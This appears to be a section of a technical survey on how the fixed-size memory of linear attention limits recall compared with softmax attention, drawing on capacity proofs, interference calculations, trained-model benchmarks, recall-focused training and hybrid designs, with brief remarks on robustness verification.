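Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved a limit for every model with a fixed-size memory. The model reads a string of L random tokens from a vocabulary of D, then a marker, and has to reproduce the whole string. Suppose the memory has M possible states. Everything the model writes after the marker depends only on the state at that point, so it can produce at most M different outputs. There are D^L equally likely strings, so the probability of an error is at least

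1 − M/D^L

If the memory holds fewer than L·log₂D − 1 bits, the model fails on more than half of the strings.

The proof assumes that the memory has a finite number of states, which is true on any physical computer but not in exact real arithmetic. It also assumes uniformly random strings, whereas ordinary text is compressible and needs fewer bits per token. It assumes nothing about the update rule, the number of parameters or the computing time, so it covers gates, the delta rule and every feature map with finitely many features.

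The same argument applies to recall. If n known keys can each have any of D values, a state that answers every query correctly determines all n values, so it needs n·log₂D bits.

Softmax attention avoids the bound because its memory grows with every token. Jelassi and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer that copies a string by taking the last n tokens it has written, finding the same run in the input and outputting the token that came next. It can fail only if the input repeats a run of n tokens. For random strings of length L over an alphabet of D tokens, the probability of a repeat is below L²/Dⁿ. With 1,000 letters from an alphabet of 26 and runs of eight, this is less than 1 in 200,000. The transformer's stored keys and values grow in proportion to L, but the bound implies that no model could do this task with much less memory.

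For real models, the bound is often too weak to explain failures. A state of 64 by 64 numbers at 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits, enough for about 4,200 random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. A model with 144 such heads, the number in GPT-2 small, could in principle store about 600,000 tokens. Lindqvist and Orvieto argue more generally that a storage limit alone does not show that capacity limits performance at practical sizes. They name smoother attention weights and a bias towards recent tokens as other possible causes.

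### Interference between stored pairs

A linear head cannot use its bits freely, because it writes by adding and reads by multiplying. Take a head without a normalizer, with the identity as its feature map and keys of length 1. After n pairs its state is Σ_j k_j v_jᵀ, and reading it with the stored key k_i gives

k_iᵀS = v_i + Σ_(j≠i) (k_j·k_i) v_j

The first term is the right value and the sum is interference. The interference vanishes if all the keys are orthogonal to one another, but a space of d dimensions can hold only d such keys. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) concluded in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* that a linear transformer may run over capacity once the sequence is longer than the number of features.

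Suppose the keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) have the values 10, 0 and 5. The state is (10, 0) + (0, 0) + (3, 4) = (13, 4). Querying it with the three keys returns 13, 4 and 11. The first two answers would be exact without the third pair.

For random keys, the overlap k_j·k_i has mean 0 and variance 1/d. If the values are independent and each coordinate has variance 1, the interference in each coordinate has variance

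(n − 1)/d

With d = 64, the noise is as strong as the signal once the memory holds 65 pairs. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) obtains nearly the same ratio, n/d, for keys with Gaussian coordinates.

Even when the noise is as strong as the signal, later layers can recover the right value by comparing the noisy output with the candidate values and choosing the best match. Suppose each value consists of 64 random entries of +1 or −1. At 65 pairs, the inner product of the output with the right value is about 64, while the products with the other values scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of about 14, so the right value nearly always has the largest product. At 640 pairs, the standard deviation is about 28, and at least one of the 639 wrong values usually has a larger product than the right one.

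*Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) shows that, with this kind of decoding and large d, no d-by-d matrix can make the right value score highest for every pair once the number of pairs grows in proportion to d². The limit applies however the matrix is produced, so a better update rule cannot remove it.

Arranging the keys well has a limited benefit. Ghriss and Chakraborty calculate the noise for keys that overlap as little as geometry permits. For d = 64, the noise matches the signal at 128 pairs instead of 65. With their squared features, the same calculation gives about 4,200 pairs, but there are 2,080 of those features, so both cases allow about two pairs per feature. The 4,200 figure is also optimistic, because at most 2,080 64-dimensional real vectors can have the equal, minimal overlaps that the calculation assumes.

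Softmax attention uses the exponential to suppress interference. Suppose the weights are exp(10·k_j·k_i), again with 64 dimensions and 65 random keys of length 1. The matching key has a weight of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The other 64 weights average about 2.2 and total about 140, which is only 0.6 per cent of the total weight. For keys with Gaussian coordinates and the usual division of scores by √64, noise equals signal at about 1.2 million pairs, according to the approximation of Zhong and colleagues.

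Similar keys remain a problem for any weight function. *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory* (2026) distinguishes the noise from using finitely many features, which shrinks as features are added, from the overlap between similar keys, which remains even with infinitely many features. A Performer with a huge number of random features would therefore still fail to distinguish two keys that softmax attention fails to distinguish.

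Interference affects robustness as well as accuracy. A typical overlap between random keys in 64 dimensions is 1/8, so if an attacker changes an unrelated token's value, an eighth of that change reaches the linear head's output. In the softmax example, a key with the same overlap passes on about 0.016 per cent of the change. Tighter verification bounds cannot remove the linear head's sensitivity, because it is a real property of the network. An attacker who can change the keys may still damage the softmax head's output badly, because its weights respond steeply to the scores.

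### Flat weights and dilution

When a head has a normalizer, the matching key also has to share a fixed total weight with the other keys. Suppose the features are ReLUs and the coordinates of the keys are independent standard Gaussians. A query equal to one of the keys gives that key, on average, π times the weight of any other key. Adding dimensions doesn't increase this ratio. With 65 keys, the matching key gets 4.7 per cent of the weight, so the output is mostly an average of all the values in the context.

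The next table compares this with softmax attention on random keys of length 1 in 64 dimensions. It gives the matching key's approximate share of the total weight, calculated from average weights.

| Other keys | ReLU features | Softmax, scale 10 | Softmax, scale 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4.7% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 999 | 0.3% | 91% | 99.8% |
| 99,999 | 0.003% | 9% | 85% |

Softmax attention also becomes diluted as the number of keys grows if its scale stays fixed. Ghriss and Chakraborty prove that any fixed scale gives a finite capacity, and that the scale must grow with the logarithm of the number of keys for the matching key to outweigh the noise. A softmax model can raise the scale by using query vectors with larger norms, but this has no such effect with ReLU features.

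Training can make the keys less alike than random ones. If two keys have no positive feature in common, a query equal to one gives no weight to the other. But with 64 nonnegative features, at most 64 keys can be separated this way, so training cannot remove all interference beyond that number, which is also where interference becomes serious.

### Finding one relevant token

*Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (Duranthon, Marion and colleagues, 2025) studies single-location regression, a task that isolates the error caused by flat attention weights. The input is L tokens, each a random Gaussian vector. A token's score is its projection on one hidden direction, and its value is its projection on another. The correct answer is the value of the token with the highest score. This answer has mean 0 and variance 1, so always predicting 0 gives a mean squared error of 1.

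A softmax head can learn the two directions and make the scores as large as it likes. Its weights then concentrate on the highest-scoring token, and its error tends to 0 for every L. The linear head in the theorem gives each token a weight of 1 plus a multiple of its score, without a normalizer. Its smallest error is

1 − (1 + f(L)²)/L

where f(L) is the expected maximum of L standard Gaussian numbers. The error is 0.34 for two tokens, 0.66 for ten, 0.93 for 100 and 0.99 for 1,000. On long inputs, the linear head is hardly better than answering 0 every time.

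The formula takes only a few steps to derive. Let s_j be the score of token j and z_j its value. Once the head has found both directions, its output is m·Σ_j (1 + a·s_j)·z_j, with m and a still to choose. The values are independent of the scores, so the expected squared error is

1 − 2m(1 + a·f(L)) + m²·L(1 + a²)

The last term grows with L because every irrelevant token adds its own variance. With the best value of m, the error is 1 − (1 + a·f(L))²/(L(1 + a²)), which is smallest when a = f(L). But f(L) grows only about as fast as √(2 ln L), so even this smallest error approaches 1 as L grows.

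The result assumes one head, unlimited training data, and a relevant direction that is the same in every input, so the head needs no learned query. The minimum is taken only over heads whose key and value directions do not mix. Duranthon and colleagues argue, with numerical support but no full proof, that gradient descent converges to such a head.

A second version of the task shifts the relevant token's score up by √ν. The linear error does vanish as ν grows, but only in proportion to 1/ν, while the softmax error falls exponentially. With 100 tokens and a shift of ten standard deviations, the linear error is still 0.50. The relevant token gets a weight of about 10, but the other 99 have weights around 1 in size, and their combined variance is about 99 against the signal's 100.

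The theorem does not cover most feature maps used in practice. Duranthon and colleagues also tested a normalized head with the weight ln(1 + eˢ). Its error was between those of the linear and softmax heads, and the gap between it and the softmax head widened on longer inputs. Normalization helped when input length varied. If the scores give no information about which token matters and inputs have one, two or three tokens with equal probability, the best linear error is 0.50 and the best softmax error is 0.39.

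Memory size does not cause this failure. Because the query is fixed, a program can compute the softmax head by keeping two running sums, one of the exponential weights and one of the weighted values. A linear-attention model with an exponential feature could therefore solve the task just as well. The theorem is evidence against using weights that grow too slowly with the score, whereas the storage bound applies to every fixed-size state.

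### Softmax attention as a recurrent network

One can also write softmax attention in recurrent form, which shows how selectivity and memory size are related. *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention* gives each power in the power series behind the polynomial feature maps its own recurrent state. The nth state has one row for each product of n key coordinates and contributes to the output with weight 1/n!. With 64-dimensional keys, the first state has 64 rows, the second 4,096 and the third 262,144. Linear attention with the identity feature map is the n = 1 term.

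In the example with 65 keys and a scale of 10, stopping the series at the square gives the matching key a weight of 61 instead of 22,000, which cuts its share of the total from 99.4 to about 35 per cent. Stopping at the tenth power brings the share back to about 99 per cent, but the largest state would then have 64¹⁰ rows, or about 10¹⁸. That is too large to store, so the recurrent form explains softmax attention but is not a practical way to run it.

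Experiments on language models with about 300 million parameters fit this account. With powers up to the tenth, the training loss was nearly the same as for softmax attention. When the queries and keys first went through ReLU or elu(x) + 1, adding powers lowered the loss, but never to the level of softmax attention. The paper suggests this is because these functions confine the vectors to the positive part of the space.

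The normalizer mattered less than the exponential. A model that kept the exponential but divided the output by its Euclidean length, instead of by the sum of the weights, followed the softmax loss closely. Replacing the exponential with ReLU features in that model made the loss clearly worse. These tests measured overall prediction, not recall, but they suggest that softmax attention's advantage comes mainly from the exponential, which linear attention removes.

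### What gates and the delta rule repair

A gate limits the number of old pairs that can interfere. With random keys in 64 dimensions and a fixed gate of 0.9, the noise on the newest pair has only about 7 per cent of the signal's power, however long the input is. But the gate also shrinks older values, so after 12 further writes a pair's signal is weaker than the noise. The head can recall only the latest 12 pairs fairly cleanly, while an ungated state could hold 65 at the same noise level.

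A gate computed from the input can stay near 1 when there is nothing to forget. *Kalman Delta Networks* (2026) points out that a single gate fades the whole state at once, while newer designs such as Kimi Delta Attention give each key coordinate its own gate. Neither kind of gate has information about which key-value pair a later query will retrieve.

Plain addition also fails when a key's value changes. If the key (1, 0) first has the value 10 and later the value 4, an additive state returns 14. The delta rule, which Schlag and colleagues brought into linear attention, adds only the difference between the new value and the stored one, so with a write strength of 1 the state returns 4. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) explains that this update is one step of gradient descent on the squared error between the stored and the new value. Softmax attention instead keeps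 both values and weights them equally unless the keys also carry information about position.

The replacement works less well when the key varies between writes. *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers* (2026) wrote an old and a new value under noisy copies of one 128-dimensional key, then measured the output's cosine similarity to the new value minus its similarity to the old one. Under the delta rule, this difference was 0.999 without noise, 0.738 at a noise level of 0.05 and 0.128 at 0.20. With additive writes, the output was no more similar to the new value than to the old one at any noise level.

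The delta rule also reduces interference between different keys. In the earlier example with three keys, the state after two pairs is (10, 0), and reading it with the third key gives 6. The value to store is 5, so the rule adds a correction of −1 along that key, which gives (9.4, −0.8). The three keys now return 9.4, −0.8 and 5, much closer to the stored values of 10, 0 and 5 than the 13, 4 and 11 returned by the additive state. The first two answers are still wrong, and no update rule could make all three right, because any state that returns 10 and 0 for the first two keys must return 6 for the third.

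*A Hippocampus for Linear Attention* (2026) describes the same limit for larger states, with new writes beyond capacity overwriting old values along the directions their keys share. Combining the delta rule with a gate does not remove this limit. *Integral DeltaNet* (2026) constructs a case with three stored answers in which Gated DeltaNet can return the two later ones only by forgetting the first. Even with the best possible gates, it gets a third of the queries wrong. The model cannot recover a value from the recurrent state once decay or overwriting has removed it.

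More capacity therefore requires a larger state, as *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) argues. The larger state reduces the recurrent form's advantage for verification. With 2,080 squared features and 64-number values, the state has 133,120 entries instead of 4,096, and a verifier that follows the recurrence has to bound all of them at every step.

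## How large the recall gap is in trained models

Storage limits and interference explain why a linear-attention model might lose an association, but they don't predict how often a trained model does. Researchers have measured this in ordinary text, by checking how well models predict words they could copy from an earlier passage, and in artificial tasks that consist only of recall.

### Early measurements

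*Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu et al., 2023) trained 17 language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the same text. It compared the perplexity of softmax attention with that of gated convolutions, which combine tokens through learned filters and multiply the result by a gate. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The best gated convolutions had perplexities up to 2.1 points higher than softmax attention.

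To find the source of the gap, Arora and colleagues singled out tokens that complete a rare pair already seen in the same text, such as "Rice" in the second mention of "Tim Rice". A pair counted as rare if it occurred at most 1,250 times in the training data, so a model was unlikely to have memorized it and had to recall it from the context. These tokens made up 6.4 per cent of the text but accounted for 82 per cent of the average gap. At about 360 million parameters, the convolutional model RWKV had a perplexity of 3.82 on them, compared with 1.98 for softmax attention. RWKV was slightly better on all other tokens. Even a softmax model with 70 million parameters predicted the repeated pairs better than a convolutional model 20 times as large.

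This was surprising because gated convolutions had solved the usual synthetic recall test perfectly. That test had a single query at the end of the input and a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens. Arora and colleagues therefore introduced multi-query associative recall, now the standard test. The model reads a list of pairs such as "A 4 B 3 C 6" and must then give the values of several keys in a different order, with a vocabulary of thousands of tokens. Two-layer softmax models with vectors of 64 numbers solved it at every length tested, up to 512 tokens. The gated convolutions exceeded 90 per cent accuracy only when their vectors had at least as many numbers as the input had tokens.

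Arora and colleagues also prove that attention can solve the task without the softmax. Their construction gives every token its own coordinate, so different keys never overlap. With the 8,192-token vocabulary in their experiments, each key would need at least 8,192 coordinates, so the proof doesn't apply to attention heads of ordinary size.

Zhang, Bhatia and colleagues tested linear attention itself in 2024, on an easier task with one query, 40 possible tokens and inputs of 128 tokens. Their four-layer softmax transformer reached 100 per cent accuracy. With linear attention, the same network reached 17 per cent using elu(x) + 1, Performer features or cosFormer, and 100 per cent using the degree-two polynomial or Hedgehog. Heads with 64 features have room for 40 keys that don't overlap, so lack of storage can't explain the failures. The feature maps that failed were those with flat attention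 weights.

Hedgehog closed only part of the gap in language modelling. Zhang, Bhatia and colleagues trained models with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles and got a perplexity of 18.6 with softmax attention, 20.8 with Hedgehog and 25.6 with elu(x) + 1.

Jelassi and colleagues proved that a fixed-size memory can't copy arbitrarily long strings, and they also ran experiments. They trained a transformer and a Mamba model, each with about 160 million parameters, to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. Mamba needed about 100 times as many training examples as the transformer. When the training strings had at most 50 letters, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the test strings became longer. A transformer with a position encoding designed for the task copied strings of 1,000 letters almost perfectly.

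In one of their tests of publicly available language models, each model read a phone book of invented names and numbers and had to give the number for one name. With 70 or more entries, a Pythia transformer with 410 million parameters did better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. Seventy ten-digit numbers contain about 2,300 bits, far less than the 65,536 bits that a single linear-attention head can hold. Mamba also had slightly lower perplexity than Pythia at similar sizes, so a model can have a good average score and still have poor recall.

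Recall also depends on the order of the input. In a lookup task where the key came after the text, Mamba did poorly on inputs longer than those in training. When the key came first, it handled longer inputs perfectly, because it could ignore everything that did not match the key. A user may avoid part of the problem by putting the question before the document.

### The gap in newer linear-attention models

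Gated convolutions and Mamba are only related to linear attention, and designers have since improved the update rules. Lindqvist and Orvieto compared softmax attention with four newer models: DeltaNet, gated linear attention, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention. Each had about 340 million parameters and 20 layers, and was trained on 15 billion tokens of educational web text in passages of 4,096 tokens. The layers around the attention followed the same design, so differences in the results should come mainly from the attention.

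The table gives the loss on text not used in training. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, measured in nats. A loss 0.69 nats higher means that the model gave the correct token half the probability. The softmax column gives the loss, and the other columns give the difference from the softmax loss.

| Tokens | Softmax | DeltaNet | Gated linear attention | Gated DeltaNet | Kimi Delta Attention |
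|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a repeated rare pair, 1 to 511 tokens back | 0.77 | +0.12 | +0.15 | +0.09 | +0.07 |
| Completing a repeated rare pair, 512 or more tokens back | 1.45 | +0.46 | +0.56 | +0.39 | +0.33 |
| All other tokens | 2.39 | +0.04 | +0.02 | +0.01 | −0.02 |

Over all distances, the linear models' loss on repeated rare pairs was 0.12 to 0.22 nats higher than softmax attention's. On other tokens, the models were nearly equal, and Kimi Delta Attention was slightly better.

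These pairs accounted for a much smaller share of the total gap than in *Zoology*. They made up only 1.7 per cent of the tokens, partly because the text and tokenization differed. Multiplying the differences by the token counts attributes at most about a fifth of the total gap to them for gated linear attention, and less than a tenth for DeltaNet. Kimi Delta Attention had a lower total loss than softmax attention despite its weaker recall, so comparing only average loss could hide the recall gap.

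Lindqvist and Orvieto then tested how much the preceding token helped models predict the second mention of individual rare tokens. When the first mention was at least 512 tokens back and a different token came before the second, the linear models trailed softmax attention by 0.02 to 0.20 nats. When the same token came before both mentions, they trailed by 0.52 to 0.85 nats, so they typically gave the correct token only 43 to 59 per cent of the probability that softmax attention gave it. Repeating the preceding token helped every model, but it helped softmax attention much more.

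The same pattern appears when models answer questions about a document. On four question-answering datasets, softmax attention averaged 29.3 per cent and Kimi Delta Attention 30.2 per cent. Lindqvist and Orvieto then replaced each question with the four words that come just before the answer in the document. Softmax attention rose to 68.7 per cent and Kimi Delta Attention to 52.6 per cent, a gap of 16 points. The original questions did not reveal this gap because models of this size often fail to understand a question or already know the answer.

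To prevent the models from relying on prior knowledge, the researchers replaced the answer throughout each document with random words, so that David Bowie, for example, became "Syrup Check". On altered TriviaQA documents, the softmax attention model gave the substitute 16.4 per cent of the time when asked the original question, and the Kimi Delta Attention model did so 14.4 per cent of the time. With the four-word cue, the figures rose to 73.8 and 60.3 per cent.

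Their full results also suggest how the gap depends on document length. The next table gives accuracy with four-word cues on the unaltered documents, including two tasks that require finding facts in web pages (SWDE) and regulatory documents (FDA).

| Task | Average length in tokens | Softmax | Kimi Delta Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 306 | 74.0 | 64.3 |
| DROP | 309 | 67.7 | 57.1 |
| TriviaQA | 346 | 84.0 | 70.3 |
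| SWDE | 1,302 | 65.8 | 36.7 |
| Natural Questions | 1,832 | 48.9 | 18.8 |
| FDA | 2,271 | 69.5 | 14.3 |

The difference grows from about 10 points on the shortest documents to 55 on the longest. The tasks also differ in other ways, so length may not be the only cause, but the trend agrees with the losses on repeated pairs. Kimi Delta Attention was also the best of the four linear models overall. On the FDA task with its original prompts, gated linear attention scored 4.4 per cent and softmax attention scored 50.5 per cent.

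### What a fixed-size state can learn to hold

A gap of this size could mean that the state is too small or that the model has not learned to use it. Lindqvist and Orvieto separated these explanations by training small models directly on multi-query recall. With 1,024 entries in the recurrent state, the models learned to retrieve about 32 associations. When they varied the state size in plain linear attention and DeltaNet, the number of associations grew in proportion, at about one for every 32 entries. In plain linear attention, changing the number of parameters from 0.27 million to 4.4 million or dividing the same state among more or fewer heads made little difference. Accuracy declined gradually as the list of pairs grew, as expected from interference.

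Each value in this task was one of 4,096 tokens, or 12 bits, so the models stored about 0.4 bits per number in the state. With 16-bit numbers, the storage bound would allow roughly 40 times as much. By the same rule, a head with a state of 64 by 64 numbers would hold 128 associations. That is about twice the 65 at which interference from random keys is as strong as the signal.

With a vocabulary the size of a language model's, the ratio was about one association per 36 entries. Each layer of the 340-million-parameter models has eight heads with states of 128 by 128 numbers, or 131,072 entries in total, so it should hold about 3,600 associations at that ratio. Lindqvist and Orvieto tested this by training a single layer on lists that grew to 4,096 pairs in a context of 16,000 tokens. DeltaNet retrieved 3,442 of the pairs and plain linear attention 3,018. The language models had trained on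 passages of only 4,096 tokens, so a lack of space in the state is unlikely to explain most of their failures.

Copying gave similar results. Single layers of the same size read 4,096 random tokens and then predicted them again, receiving the correct previous token at each step. Plain linear attention got 91.4 per cent right and DeltaNet 90.4 per cent, but Kimi Delta Attention got only 48.5 per cent because its gates erased more than half of the stored information at every token in 44 per cent of the key coordinates. Training had not corrected this. Kimi Delta Attention was the best of the linear language models, so gates that work well for ordinary text can prevent a layer from using its memory when it has to remember everything.

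A copying test of complete language models shows most clearly that standard training can leave a model's recall well below its capacity. After standard training, softmax attention predicted the second copy of a 2,048-token passage with 95.4 per cent accuracy and DeltaNet with 56 per cent. With 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet's accuracy was close to 50 per cent, about what it achieved without seeing the first copy. Lindqvist and Orvieto then trained both models to copy, and DeltaNet's accuracy at 4,096 tokens rose to 99.8 per cent with the same architecture and state size.

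The linear model, DeltaNet, did better than softmax attention on longer passages. At 8,192 tokens, beyond the lengths used in the copying training, softmax attention fell to 3 per cent, probably because its position encoding did not extend that far. DeltaNet still reached 62 per cent at 16,384 tokens, and further training raised this to 98 per cent. However, DeltaNet's accuracy at ordinary next-token prediction, with no passage to copy, fell from 49.4 to 22.4 per cent after the first round of copying training.

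### Training for recall

A fixed-size state limits recall, but these results show that the language models did not reach that limit. The gap instead arises in training. Better recall improves predictions on fewer than 2 per cent of the tokens, so standard training provides only a weak signal for it, and softmax attention learns to copy from this signal much more easily than linear attention does.

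Lindqvist and Orvieto therefore tried to strengthen the signal without giving up ordinary language modelling. One change to the training copies short passages, averaging 64 tokens, to a later point in the same text until they make up about 10 per cent of it. Another gives more weight to tokens that the model predicts better with distant context. For each token, a second calculation finds the log-probability that the model assigns when it can use at most 512 tokens of context. If the full context raises the log-probability by Δ, and Δ is more than 1, the token gets the weight

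min(e^Δ, 5)

and otherwise it gets a weight of 1. The total weight is then rescaled so that the average stays at 1. A token that becomes four times as likely with the full context therefore counts four times as much as an ordinary token, before rescaling. The method can't help with a distant cue that the model has not yet begun to use, because Δ is then close to zero.

They applied both changes during the last 20 per cent of training. Averaged over the four linear models, accuracy with the original prompts rose by 18.5 percentage points on the two tasks that involve extracting facts from documents and by 5.2 points on question answering. When they applied both changes throughout the training of Kimi Delta Attention, its extraction accuracy rose from 21.0 to 48.9 per cent, close to the 52.1 per cent of softmax attention with standard training.

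Softmax attention also benefits from the same training, so comparing an improved linear model with an unimproved softmax model favours the linear one. With both changes applied during the last fifth of training, softmax attention reached 65.4 per cent on extraction. The table shows the difference in loss from a softmax model on repeated rare pairs at least 512 tokens apart.

| Model | Both with standard training | Recall training against standard softmax | Both with recall training |
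|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | +0.46 | −0.04 | +0.32 |
| Gated linear attention | +0.56 | −0.03 | +0.34 |
| Gated DeltaNet | +0.39 | −0.09 | +0.28 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | +0.33 | −0.15 | +0.22 |

Recall training brings every linear model below the loss of the standard softmax model. When both kinds of model are trained this way, the gap between them shrinks by only 29 to 40 per cent. Lindqvist and Orvieto are therefore right that linear models have unused capacity, but softmax attention apparently has some too.

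The training also raised the linear models' perplexity on two standard text benchmarks by an average of 2.0 points. For Kimi Delta Attention, the loss on unseen text rose by 0.054 nats, more than the original gap between any of the four linear models and softmax attention on ordinary tokens. Raising the target share of copied text from 22 to 58 per cent slightly reduced recall and nearly tripled the increase in language-modelling loss.

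The improved models were also unreliable in tests where they had to repeat a number or phrase hidden in a long text. Kimi Delta Attention with recall training throughout retrieved a number from natural text in 99 per cent of cases at 2,000 tokens, 40 per cent at 4,000 and 97 per cent at 8,000. When given the correct previous tokens of the answer, it predicted at least 95 per cent of the tokens correctly at all three lengths. The information was therefore mostly available, but a single wrong token made the whole answer wrong. In the same task at 4,000 tokens, with a colon added to the prompt, recall training reduced Gated DeltaNet's accuracy from 72 to 4 per cent.

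These experiments used small language models and fairly short texts, and each comparison of training methods relied on one run per setting. The evidence from larger models is older and concerns other designs. Arora and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter RWKV model became sharply worse as the number of queries grew, while the Llama-2 transformer stayed accurate. Larger models have larger states, but users also give them longer inputs. If all 20 layers in the models of Lindqvist and Orvieto stored different associations at the measured rate, they would hold about 73,000 in total. This is ample for 4,096 tokens, but too few for a model that has to remember everything in a million-token input.

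### Keeping some softmax layers

Designers can also restore recall by using softmax attention in a few layers and a more efficient method in the rest. Lindqvist and Orvieto cite the recall gap as one reason for such hybrids, including Olmo Hybrid (2026). Jelassi and colleagues also recommended this approach.

Arora and colleagues built an early version from simple gated convolutions and three softmax layers, which made up about 6 per cent of the layers. They also tried limiting the softmax to certain tokens. The table gives the perplexity of their models with about 360 million parameters.

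| Network | All tokens | Repeated rare pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention in every layer | 9.44 | 1.98 |
| Gated convolutions only | 11.01 | 5.98 |
| With three softmax layers | 8.59 | 1.95 |
| With three softmax layers, only for tokens seen before | 9.54 | 2.35 |
| With three softmax layers, only for random tokens | 12.94 | 6.17 |

Three full softmax layers were enough for the convolutional model to match the pure transformer on recall and beat it overall, with 18 per cent less computation. Applying softmax attention only to tokens that had already occurred in the text removed most of the recall gap, whereas applying it to random tokens did not help. This supports the view that the convolutional model needed softmax attention mainly for recall. The experiment used convolutions instead of linear attention, so the best proportion of softmax layers may be different for a linear-attention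 hybrid.

A hybrid model keeps little of the advantage that linear attention was expected to have for verification. A single softmax layer puts the whole network outside Tarski's decision procedure, even if every other layer is algebraic. A verifier based on bounds needs good relaxations for the softmax as well as for feature products and any gates or delta-rule updates. It has fewer softmax layers to bound than in a full softmax transformer, but most of the looseness that Ataei measured in GPT-2 came from other operations.

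Restricting the softmax to selected tokens also complicates verification. If an attacker can replace words, a repeated token may become new, so the softmax layer stops processing it. The output can then jump, and the verifier has to check each possible selection separately. Arora and colleagues also trained a version that learns to score tokens and applies the softmax only to the highest-scoring ones. There, even a small change to the vectors can alter the selection.

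### Image classifiers

Linear attention loses less accuracy in image classification, which rarely requires the model to retrieve one exact item. A classifier can combine evidence from many parts of an image, and an average over them may be enough.

When Zhang, Bhatia and colleagues converted the image classifier ViT-B/16 to linear attention, it lost only 0.8 percentage points of accuracy with the Hedgehog feature map and 3.3 with the ReLU map, which contains no exponentials. Both maps first learned to imitate the original softmax model's attention weights, so the loss may be larger without such a model to imitate.

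Models trained from scratch also show little or no loss on two image tasks from Long Range Arena, a benchmark for long inputs. One task is to classify an image given as a sequence of pixels, and the other, Pathfinder, is to decide whether a line connects two points. The table gives the benchmark's published accuracies, which Zhang, Bhatia and colleagues reproduce, for these tasks and for ListOps, which requires evaluating nested operations on lists of digits.

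| Model | Image classification | Pathfinder | ListOps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax transformer | 42.4 | 71.4 | 36.4 |
| Linear attention with elu(x) + 1 | 42.3 | 75.3 | 16.1 |
| Performer | 42.8 | 77.1 | 18.0 |

Linear attention matched softmax attention on image classification and beat it on Pathfinder, but it was only about half as accurate on ListOps. The image-classification scores are low for every model, partly because a sequence of pixels hides the picture's two-dimensional structure, so they are weaker evidence than the ViT-B/16 results.

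ViT-B/16, with 12 layers, is far too large for current complete verifiers. The vision transformers that GenBaB verified had one or two layers. Zhang, Bhatia and colleagues did not test networks that small, where each attention layer matters more and there are fewer later layers to correct its errors. A fair test would train the same small classifier with softmax attention and with ReLU linear attention, then compare accuracy and the share of images that a verifier can prove robust.
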